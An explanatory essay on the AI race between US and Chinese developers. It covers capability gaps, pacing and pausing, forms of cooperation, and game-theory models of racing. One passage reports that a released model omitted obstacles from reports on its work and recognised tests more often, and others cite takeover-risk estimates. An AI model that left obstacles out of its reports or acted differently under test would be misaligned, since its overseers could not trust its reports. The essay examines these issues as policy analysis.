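# Does competition among AI developers rule out cooperation?

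## What is the AI race, and what would cooperation consist of?

The AI race is the competition among a small group of companies, most of them in the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The two governments are also involved, since they regulate the companies and see the technology as a source of national strength. Executives and officials often say that they cannot slow down or accept shared limits because a rival would overtake them. The strength of that claim depends on how close the rivals are and what kind of cooperation is proposed, since a short delay by one company raises very different difficulties from a treaty between two states.

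Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical values inside it, until the model does well at its tasks. The first stage, pretraining, uses vast amounts of data and compute (the processing power of specialised chips). A developer is racing if it works as fast as it can because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Companies also move quickly for ordinary reasons, such as customer demand for better products, so some of that speed would remain even if every rival slowed down.

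### Who is competing, and for what

Five American companies matter most: OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In China the leading developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM), though Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu also develop models. DeepSeek and its Chinese peers built their following on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

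The group of Chinese developers has grown fast. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make frontier or near-frontier models. By autumn 2026, Chinese developers had released 16 models in one month, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*.

The most visible prize for the companies is money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The sums are smaller in China, where Moonshot's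 latest funding round valued it at about $50 billion.

A lead also gives a company influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can push its competitors to adopt careful practices by showing that they are possible, and that this push is stronger when the company is ahead. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

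Governments have their own reasons to compete. An Anthropic policy paper on the United States and China in 2028 makes a common American argument that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the American talk of slowing down an attempt to keep a monopoly and shut China out of the global governance of AI. NDTV Profit reported a similar suspicion about American companies from a DeepSeek engineer, who did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. One engineer and one newspaper do not establish a government's policy, but they suggest that China is partly seeking independence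 from the products and rules of an American leader in AI.

### How far apart they are

Amodei said in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a real concession, so he had some reason to make the gaps sound small, but other measurements mostly support his figures.

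Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models and combines nine evaluations into one index, published these scores on 27 October:

| Developer | Country | Highest-scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
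| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

Google looked well behind on that date. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that within weeks Google had a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic needed a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, to pass it with a score of 65. Such frequent changes in the lead are consistent with Amodei's "few months" among the American companies.

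Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one leading Chinese model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Both the seven-month average and the eight-month estimate fall within Amodei's range.

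The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, though. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of its evaluations in October, the leader's margin over the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12. Rankings based on users' votes also vary by task. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) summarised the Arena rankings for 16 to 22 November, in which the best Chinese model stood 22nd overall, while Alibaba's Qwen4 Max stood ninth for building web pages. These votes record what people like, which is not quite the same as what a model can do.

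Release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to publish quickly. The article gives a personal estimate that accounting for this would add about two months to the lead.

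The same article examines how much of China's position depends on following closely behind. It starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should alone give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers win back about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They can also buy older training data cheaply, or read about methods that American laboratories have already proven. By the article's own account, the evidence for the six-and-a-half-month estimate is thin. If it is even roughly right, an American slowdown would shorten the lead by less than the length of the slowdown, because the followers would have fewer new models to learn from.

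### Why speed may affect safety

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, in a repeating loop. A model that helps engineers write code and run experiments helps them build the next model sooner, and the next model helps more. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei distinguishes this assistance from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human participation.

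The assisted stage has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI assistance explained much of the increase. Well-specified tasks are only part of research, so the overall speed-up could be smaller. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to meet the "High" threshold for self-improvement on OpenAI's own scale, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

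How strongly the loop will accelerate progress is uncertain. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls the amount of acceleration hard to predict but says there is a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

Speed matters because safety work takes time, and more money can't easily shorten it. Researchers have to find out how a new model behaves, work out why, change the training and test again. If the next model arrives before they finish, they start over with a system that may be harder to examine. GPT-6.2 is a small example. Infobae reports that both versions omit obstacles from reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and that the larger version shows more signs of recognising a test. OpenAI released them while it was still investigating the causes of the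 omissions.

Amodei's case for slowing down is that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as humans intend. He wrote this in a September essay, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the passage.

It also matters when the extra time comes. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the most valuable months come late, when haste is more dangerous and the AI systems themselves could do useful safety research. A fixed cut in research compute would add most of its time earlier, when AI is less capable. The group supposes that advancing at full speed from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would carry a 75 percent chance of an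 irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent without giving up the lead over China. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual risks.

There is also a safety argument against slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected in September that slowing down lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts part of this. He says democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over China allows, and that if they slowed more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. A dispute about whether China is six or thirteen months behind is therefore partly a dispute about how much the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

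### Pacing and pausing

Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A pause stops a defined activity, such as training or release, for a set time or until developers meet some condition. Under one AI Futures Project proposal, the government would require each company to use a minimum share of its compute to serve outside customers with existing models. This rule could either pace or pause development, depending on the share. If the minimum were 70 percent, companies could continue research more slowly with the remaining compute. Raising it to 100 percent would impose a pause, because no compute would be left for training.

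A short pause can therefore be a way to pace development. Anthropic's six-week delay holds back one training run while the rest of the company's work continues. This is consistent with Amodei's view that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", since he is referring to development as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much stronger measure, a permanent legal ban on AI too powerful for people to control. ChinaTalk's article does not count withholding a finished model from the public as pacing, because capabilities inside the company keep growing.

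### Five forms of cooperation

The mildest form is unilateral restraint, in which a developer holds back without any promise from others and hopes they will do the same. Anthropic did this when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and published the decision in the hope that it would be useful to others. Such restraint becomes cooperation only if someone follows, and rivals may not be able to tell whether the developer held back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date.

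In a conditional commitment, a developer promises to hold back if named others do the same. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did too, and Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep. That objection applies more to the breadth of the condition than to conditional commitments in general. A pledge that depended on two named companies, and on an event outsiders could observe, would be much easier to trigger.

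An industry agreement on pace goes further, because the developers settle the terms together. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers adopt common capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's motive, according to its *People must remain in control of the future*, is that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether others apply comparable standards. Such an agreement needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping their commitments. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that the proposal names no one to do the checking and no penalty for a breach. Amodei's three-step plan of September includes one possible way to verify compliance, the embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an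 employee's.

The fourth form is a law that binds every domestic developer. Amodei has proposed one under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A law can carry penalties, and it removes the fear that a domestic competitor will take advantage of a company's caution, but it cannot bind developers in other countries.

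Governments would need an international agreement to limit the pace of AI development across countries. The United States and China might, for example, each forbid their developers to train models above a set capability level until inspectors from both countries had approved the safeguards. No such agreement exists. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them talk in an emergency but would not limit the pace of development.

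This order roughly follows how many independent parties must agree and how much checking they need. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require pacing today with little setup time, whereas Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. A law might therefore be easier to achieve than the industry agreement ranked below it. Broader cooperation can also burden each participant less, because a company that holds back alone bears the whole commercial loss, while a law would slow its domestic competitors too.

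### Three ways an option can be closed

People who reject these arrangements often say that competition leaves no choice. An option can be closed off in three senses: it may be impossible, the chooser may lose too much by taking it, or nobody may have examined it.

An imaginary American developer has a four-month lead over its nearest rival. Its safety team asks the board to delay the next training run by three months, under an agreement that the rival will wait too. The board refuses, and a spokesman says the company cannot stop while others keep going.

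The company's lawyers may have advised that competition law forbids two rivals from setting a joint timetable. That would block the proposal, at least until a government grants an exemption.

Or perhaps the lawyers see no obstacle, but the finance department doubts that the rival will keep its word. If the rival broke it, the company's lead would shrink from four months to one and two large customers would leave. The company could accept the delay but judges the risk too great. Better verification or customers willing to wait might change that judgement.

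In the third case, nobody has consulted the lawyers or the finance department. A director says the other developers will never slow down, and the meeting moves on because everyone has heard this many times. Delaying might be illegal or ruinous, or it might cost little. Nobody at the company knows which, but its spokesman says the same sentence as in the first two cases.

A sound reason against one option does not rule out the others. If lawyers advise against a joint timetable, the company can still delay alone or support a law that would delay everyone. The ground lost by delaying also depends on the rival. Three months would use up most of this company's lead over its American rival, but only a quarter to a half of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers.

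Amodei's rejection of a pause also mixes several reasons. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason concerns what happens if only one side stops, while the other two would hold even if everyone stopped together. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, the obstacle is getting the others to join. If he would not, he objects to the pause itself for reasons other than competition.

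## Do the incentives leave any choice but to race?

A company that would slow down if its rivals did may still race because it expects them to. Whether that is a good reason depends on what the company gains and loses in each case. Researchers have built several models of AI races using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous AI is, how much the winner gains and whether rivals can respond to each other.

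### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who say that racing is unavoidable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) illustrates it with two players deciding whether to build weapons. A player gives up 1 unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other.

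| A's payoff, B's payoff | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and nothing by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. Building is better either way, and B faces the same choice, so both build and each loses 1.

Even a prisoner's dilemma leaves some room for cooperation. A law that fined builders more than 9 units would make holding back the better choice whatever the other player does. Repetition can also help, because each player can threaten to build in every later round if the other ever breaks an agreement to hold back. A player who breaks it then gains 9 once and loses 1 in every later round, and ends up worse off if they value each round at more than 90 percent of the one before. But the threat works only if there are later rounds, so it is unlikely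 to deter a company that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate permanently.

Grace then makes the technology in the game dangerous. If anyone builds it, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. Otherwise the payoffs are the same as before. A player who builds alone spends 1 unit and has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, so its expected payoff is −1. The player who held back loses 10 whether or not the disaster happens. If both build, each spends 1 and has an even chance of losing 10, for an expected payoff of −6.

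| A's payoff, B's payoff | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A should now do whatever B does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag, which both prefer. The game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both hold back, so an agreement to do so would be self-enforcing. In the other, both build, and neither wants to stop alone.

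Which game the players are in depends only on the order of the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point about similar tables. The sizes of the payoffs still affect how much the players must trust each other. With Grace's numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that B will. If A would lose 30 units instead of 10 when B wins, perhaps because B is a hostile government, the required confidence rises to 93 percent. Two players who both prefer restraint can therefore end up racing because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

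### How much danger changes the game

In Grace's example, the probability of disaster determines which game the players are in. Below 45 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45 and 90 percent, it is a stag hunt. Above 90 percent, a player should hold back even if the other builds. The exact percentages follow from invented payoffs.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general rule. Suppose a company builds while its rival holds back. It causes a disaster with probability p and wins the race with probability 1 − p. Let W be the value of winning and D the cost of disaster, both compared with a world in which nobody builds. The company gains from building only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once p exceeds W/(W + D). If D equals W, the threshold is 50 percent. If D is nine times W,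 the threshold is 10 percent, and according to the post, both Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more.

This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, because a company whose rival is holding back cannot lose. So even if a Chinese victory would be terrible, that alone does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma. It does give a company reason to demand more assurance that its rival will hold back before holding back itself, as in the example where the required confidence rose to 93 percent.

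The rule depends on how the value of winning compares with the harm of a disaster, which nobody can measure. One reader replied to the post that the two might be equally large, since the winner could use vast resources for its own purposes. A leader who believes this would race alone unless the risk of disaster exceeded 50 percent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic result, that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Standard investment theory recommends waiting when a mistake would be costly and irreversible, but in this model the advantage of coming first is so large that the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting. Something similar happens in the stag hunt. A player who is certain that the other will build faces the same disaster whether or not it builds too, so making the disaster worse gives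 it no additional reason to hold back. This argument is much weaker when a player can influence what its rival does.

### Cutting safety to win

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models teams competing to build AI first. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails to do so, the result is a disaster for everyone.

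A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team lowers its safety level until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added danger.

Less enmity always makes the outcome safer in this model, and having fewer teams usually does. More information about capabilities can make it more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, dropping every precaution is worth half the full range of capability. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public.

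Public information can be dangerous because the leader learns when a rival is close. With full information and an enmity of 1, the leading team's safety level equals its lead, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Frontier developers are close to this case because they test one another's released models and are often only a few months apart. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information.

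The teams in this model choose only once, which limits what the model can show about cooperation. They can learn how close the race is, but they cannot use that information to respond to a rival that speeds up. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs.

### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can respond to each other. Each chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the total of its past progress.

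A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A company that develops at speed g keeps level with the threshold, while one at full speed rises above it. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, disaster can strike at any time, at a rate λ called the hazard, and would permanently end both companies' profits.

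Until then, a company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, equal progress raises both companies' profits. The companies discount future profit at rate r.

Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, with r = 0.10 a year, α − β = 0.05 and g = 0.5. If both companies pace, they advance at half speed. Their profits grow by 2.5 percent a year without any danger, and each company is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.075, or 13.3 times its current annual profit.

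If both companies race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, each company is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/0.10, or 10 times its current profit, which is clearly less than it would be worth if both paced. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard is 2.5 percent a year, and below that both companies would rather race together than pace together.

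### Why "better for both" may not be enough

Testing whether the companies would pace requires separate values for α and β. Let α be 0.20 and β be 0.15, so that a company's own progress is worth much more to it than progress that both make.

Companies that race gain half a unit of capability a year more than they would by pacing, so gaining an extra full unit takes two years. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, the risk over that time is about 10 percent. If both companies gain the unit, each one's profit rises by only about 5 percent, which does not justify the risk. But if one company gains it while the other's progress stays the same, its profit rises by about 20 percent, which is enough to justify the risk.

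A company facing a rival that always races should therefore race as well. Slowing would cost it 20 percent of its profit for each unit of capability and save at most 10 percent in hazard. It might save nothing, because when the companies are level and only one slows, the danger to both still depends on the one that races. Pacing can still last because a company that pulls ahead can expect its rival to start racing too. Its extra progress would then bring roughly the 5 percent gain from racing together, instead of 20 percent.

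Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With these numbers they are 2.5 and 10 percent:

| Hazard per year | Which pattern is stable? |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Only racing |
| 2.5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

Pacing is better for both companies only when the hazard is above the lower cutoff. An agreement to pace can then be self-enforcing if each company can see the other's progress. But racing is also stable until the hazard reaches the upper cutoff, so between the two cutoffs the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. The width of this range depends on α. If α were 0.06 and the difference between α and β remained 0.05, the upper cutoff would be only 3 percent, and racing would no longer be stable at a 5 percent hazard.

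In one of the paper's examples, a company with a small lead slows down, but its rival never does. The leader resumes racing once the rival catches up, and ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. The parameters are invented, and a company with a larger lead would have more to lose, but testing whether a rival will slow need not be ruinous.

Even when pacing is stable, a leader that starts far above the safety threshold may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and the danger would continue during the wait. An agreement that would hold today could therefore fail later if capabilities move much further ahead of safety.

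The most profitable agreement is not always the safest. With the numbers above, the two companies could both do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each would accept some danger during its rival's turn in return for a turn of its own.

### Hidden progress and faster safety research

So far each company has been able to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that learn of each other's progress only when a model is deployed, after a fixed delay. A company can then break the agreement and race unobserved until its new models come out. Even if its rival responds immediately, the cheater keeps the lead it has built.

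Pacing fails below the lower cutoff regardless of the delay, and can survive any delay above the upper one. Between them, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about 4.7 years at a hazard of 5 percent, but only about eleven months at 3 percent. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, so in this example secrecy would be a serious problem mainly when pacing is only slightly better than racing. The paper suggests that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay.

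This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where more information made the race more dangerous. But in that paper's model, each team makes one irrevocable choice, so it can use information about a close rival only to cut its own precautions. In a continuing race, a company can also use the information to detect cheating and respond, which makes cheating less attractive.

Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, companies that pace can advance at 80 percent of full speed and would gain little more by racing. The lower cutoff falls from 2.5 to 1 percent and the upper from 10 to 4 percent, so at a hazard of 5 percent only pacing remains stable. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities, because racing companies then move into danger only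 slowly.

### How much the prize adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much faster companies race than they would under a common rule. Its model runs from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, the same period as the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. Three identical companies each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research. They devote 5 percent to safety and use the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

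When the companies race, they put half their compute into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their combined value, they would finish in 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent. This rule would be close to a pause, since only 0.06 percent of compute would go to capability research. If the rule could delay progress by no more than a year, they would finish in 30 months and the risk would be 47 percent.

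The gap is so large because a single company judges delay differently from the group. Under the common rule, one more month is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing company would wait the extra month only if it lowered the hazard by 8.3 points. The threshold rises by 0.5 points because each company counts only its own third of the hazard it creates, and by another 7.5 because a company that delays alone is more likely to lose the prize.

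The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which incentive is removed first. If speed no longer improved a company's chance of winning, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If each company first had to count all the hazard it created, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent, and the failure to count harm to others becomes the larger cause.

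One company's restraint helps only partly. When it cuts research to 0.06 percent of its compute, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, since they now compete mainly with each other. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller, the rivals would react to a small slowdown by speeding up.

Gan is less optimistic than Fudenberg and Koh about safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress makes racing less attractive. In Gan's, raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk under racing from 75 to 54 percent, but it also leads the companies to put 75 percent of their compute into capability research, because a lower hazard gives them less reason to go slowly. Safety progress helps in both models, but Gan's result suggests that part of the benefit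 would be lost without a limit on speed.

### What the model assumes

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, along with the number of companies and the 40 percent risk under good regulation. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that racing companies devote half of it to research and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Gan then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes devoting half of compute to research the companies' best choice.

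The model produces the 69 months and the effects of removing each incentive, but these results depend on those assumptions. If full-speed development took 36 months, the common rule would lengthen it to 84. If it took less than about 13 months, or if the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, a 50 percent research share would not be the best choice, however strong the contest. The results are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting timelines.

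The companies in Gan's model also choose their research share once and keep it. They cannot punish a rival that breaks an agreement, so it is unsurprising that a voluntary pledge to slow down fails. Gan accepts that the result could change if companies responded to visible leads, and such responses make pacing stable in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis.

### Racing and being rewarded for racing

Gan works out how large the reward for speed must be if racing companies are acting in their own interest, but they may not be. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes a situation that rewards racing from one in which people are merely racing. She imagines champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess does not make the event a chess tournament, and any of them who wants a prize has the wrong strategy.

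She also imagines several enemy cities racing each other to pull wooden horses through their gates. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste doesn't by itself show that a city should bring in its own horse.

The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing serious risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Grace argues that both justifications require incentives that reward speed, and that it isn't enough for everyone to be going fast.

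In a stag hunt, or between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, racing is a company's best choice if its rivals race, but not if they slow down. Companies may therefore race for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might welcome an agreement but would cheat unless cheating carried a penalty. In a stag hunt, it would keep the agreement once it was confident that the others would. A company that prefers racing even to a perfectly enforced slowdown would slow down only if new evidence about the danger changed its mind or a law forced it to.

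Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country or company that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. The opponents' response can then make racing look necessary. If the argument is right, leaders should count that response as a drawback of their own decision to race, instead of treating their opponents' speed as fixed.

### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh consider only two companies. With more, trust becomes harder. If a company has five rivals and is 90 percent sure that each will hold back, the chance that all five do is 59 percent if their choices are independent, well below the 80 percent required in Grace's stag hunt. In Gan's model, the risk when companies race rises from 53 percent with two companies to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

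It is unclear how many developers an agreement would need to include. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But very few organisations can train a frontier model, so an agreement could start with far fewer members. It would need to expand if catching up became cheaper.

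Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though states have different interests from companies. A government that cares about its citizens' lives would have more to lose from a disaster than a company that cares only about profit, so it would have more reason to pace. But it might also see a rival's lead as a threat to its security, which would make racing more attractive. We cannot tell from the models which effect is larger.

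Disagreement about risk may be a harder problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies know the hazard, but real developers have to guess. With the numbers used above, a company that estimates the hazard at 5 percent a year would prefer to pace together, while a rival that estimates it at 1 percent would prefer that both race. Assurances of good faith would not change the rival's mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the least cautious developer may therefore determine the outcome for everyone.

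If new research persuaded the second company that the hazard was at least 2.5 percent, it would also prefer pacing together. Grace goes further and argues that if AI is so dangerous that building it is a bad choice even for the builder, accurate information could prevent most of the race without a treaty. She compares this with eating sand, which nearly everyone avoids without any agreement because it isn't in their interest.

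Finally, the people who run AI companies care about more than profit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a company only its future profits, so human extinction is no worse for it than bankruptcy. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted the losses to society. Personal motives can also favour speed. A reader of the LessWrong post points out that a leader might expect advanced AI to save him from dying of old age, in which case he could die during a long delay.

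Some leaders also believe that they would handle powerful AI more responsibly than their rivals. Grace gives an example in which this belief does not justify racing. The rival is somewhat more likely to misuse AI and invests everything in capabilities, and unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. A company that devotes itself entirely to safety gives up its 50 percent chance of finishing first, but half the value of its safety work carries over to the rival. In her model, the company should put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace says that the model is probably not very good and that plausible changes to its inputs can reverse the answer.

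## How does competition narrow the options people consider?

Game theory models usually assume that a company knows all its options and compares them. Real boards have limited time, and competition may affect which options they discuss. A company might keep racing even though slowing down would serve it better, because nobody has worked out what it would lose by slowing down.

Researchers and commentators have proposed several ways competition could narrow the options people consider. Some of their evidence comes from settings unrelated to AI, such as navy teams and phone makers. The evidence about AI is more relevant but less rigorous, because it consists mainly of political statements and simulation games.

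### Falling back on familiar responses

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that people and organisations become more rigid when something threatens their vital interests. They take in less information, and control passes to fewer people, usually at the top. Both changes push them towards the response they know best. For an AI developer whose rival has just released a stronger model, that would presumably mean training and releasing its own next model sooner.

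How a threat affects a group depends on where its members think it comes from. If they blame an outsider and expect to win, Staw and colleagues predict that they will give their leaders more support, press one another to agree and ignore unusual proposals. If they blame their own organisation or expect to lose, dissent should grow and the leaders should lose support. Both could happen at an AI developer, where employees who mainly fear a rival have reason to unite, while those who fear what their own company is building have reason to object, as the signatories of the July 2026 statement on pacing did.

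Staw and colleagues thought that falling back on a familiar response could be right when conditions change gradually, because what worked before will probably work again. It becomes dangerous when conditions change so much that past experience no longer applies. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about which kind of change the next generation of models will bring.

Staw and colleagues based their thesis on existing studies, and much of the research on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. Later tests have given mixed results. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) tested the claim about control on 78 students at a US Navy technical school. Each student saw his partner only on video, and the partner was either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. The student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw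 his partner's answer and then made a final choice. The patterns gave no basis for choosing, and the partner usually disagreed. To create stress, the researchers told some students that tear gas would enter the room and that only their own score would count for the team.

Under stress, students of both higher and lower rank accepted their partner's answer more often. Students who outranked their partner kept their own answer in 73 percent of disagreements without stress and 60 percent with it. For students of lower rank, the share fell from 57 to 41 percent. This counts against the idea that stress concentrates control at the top by making leaders listen less. However, each question had only two possible answers, so the study did not test whether people under stress look for a third option. A group whose members all defer more readily may also settle on one view sooner.

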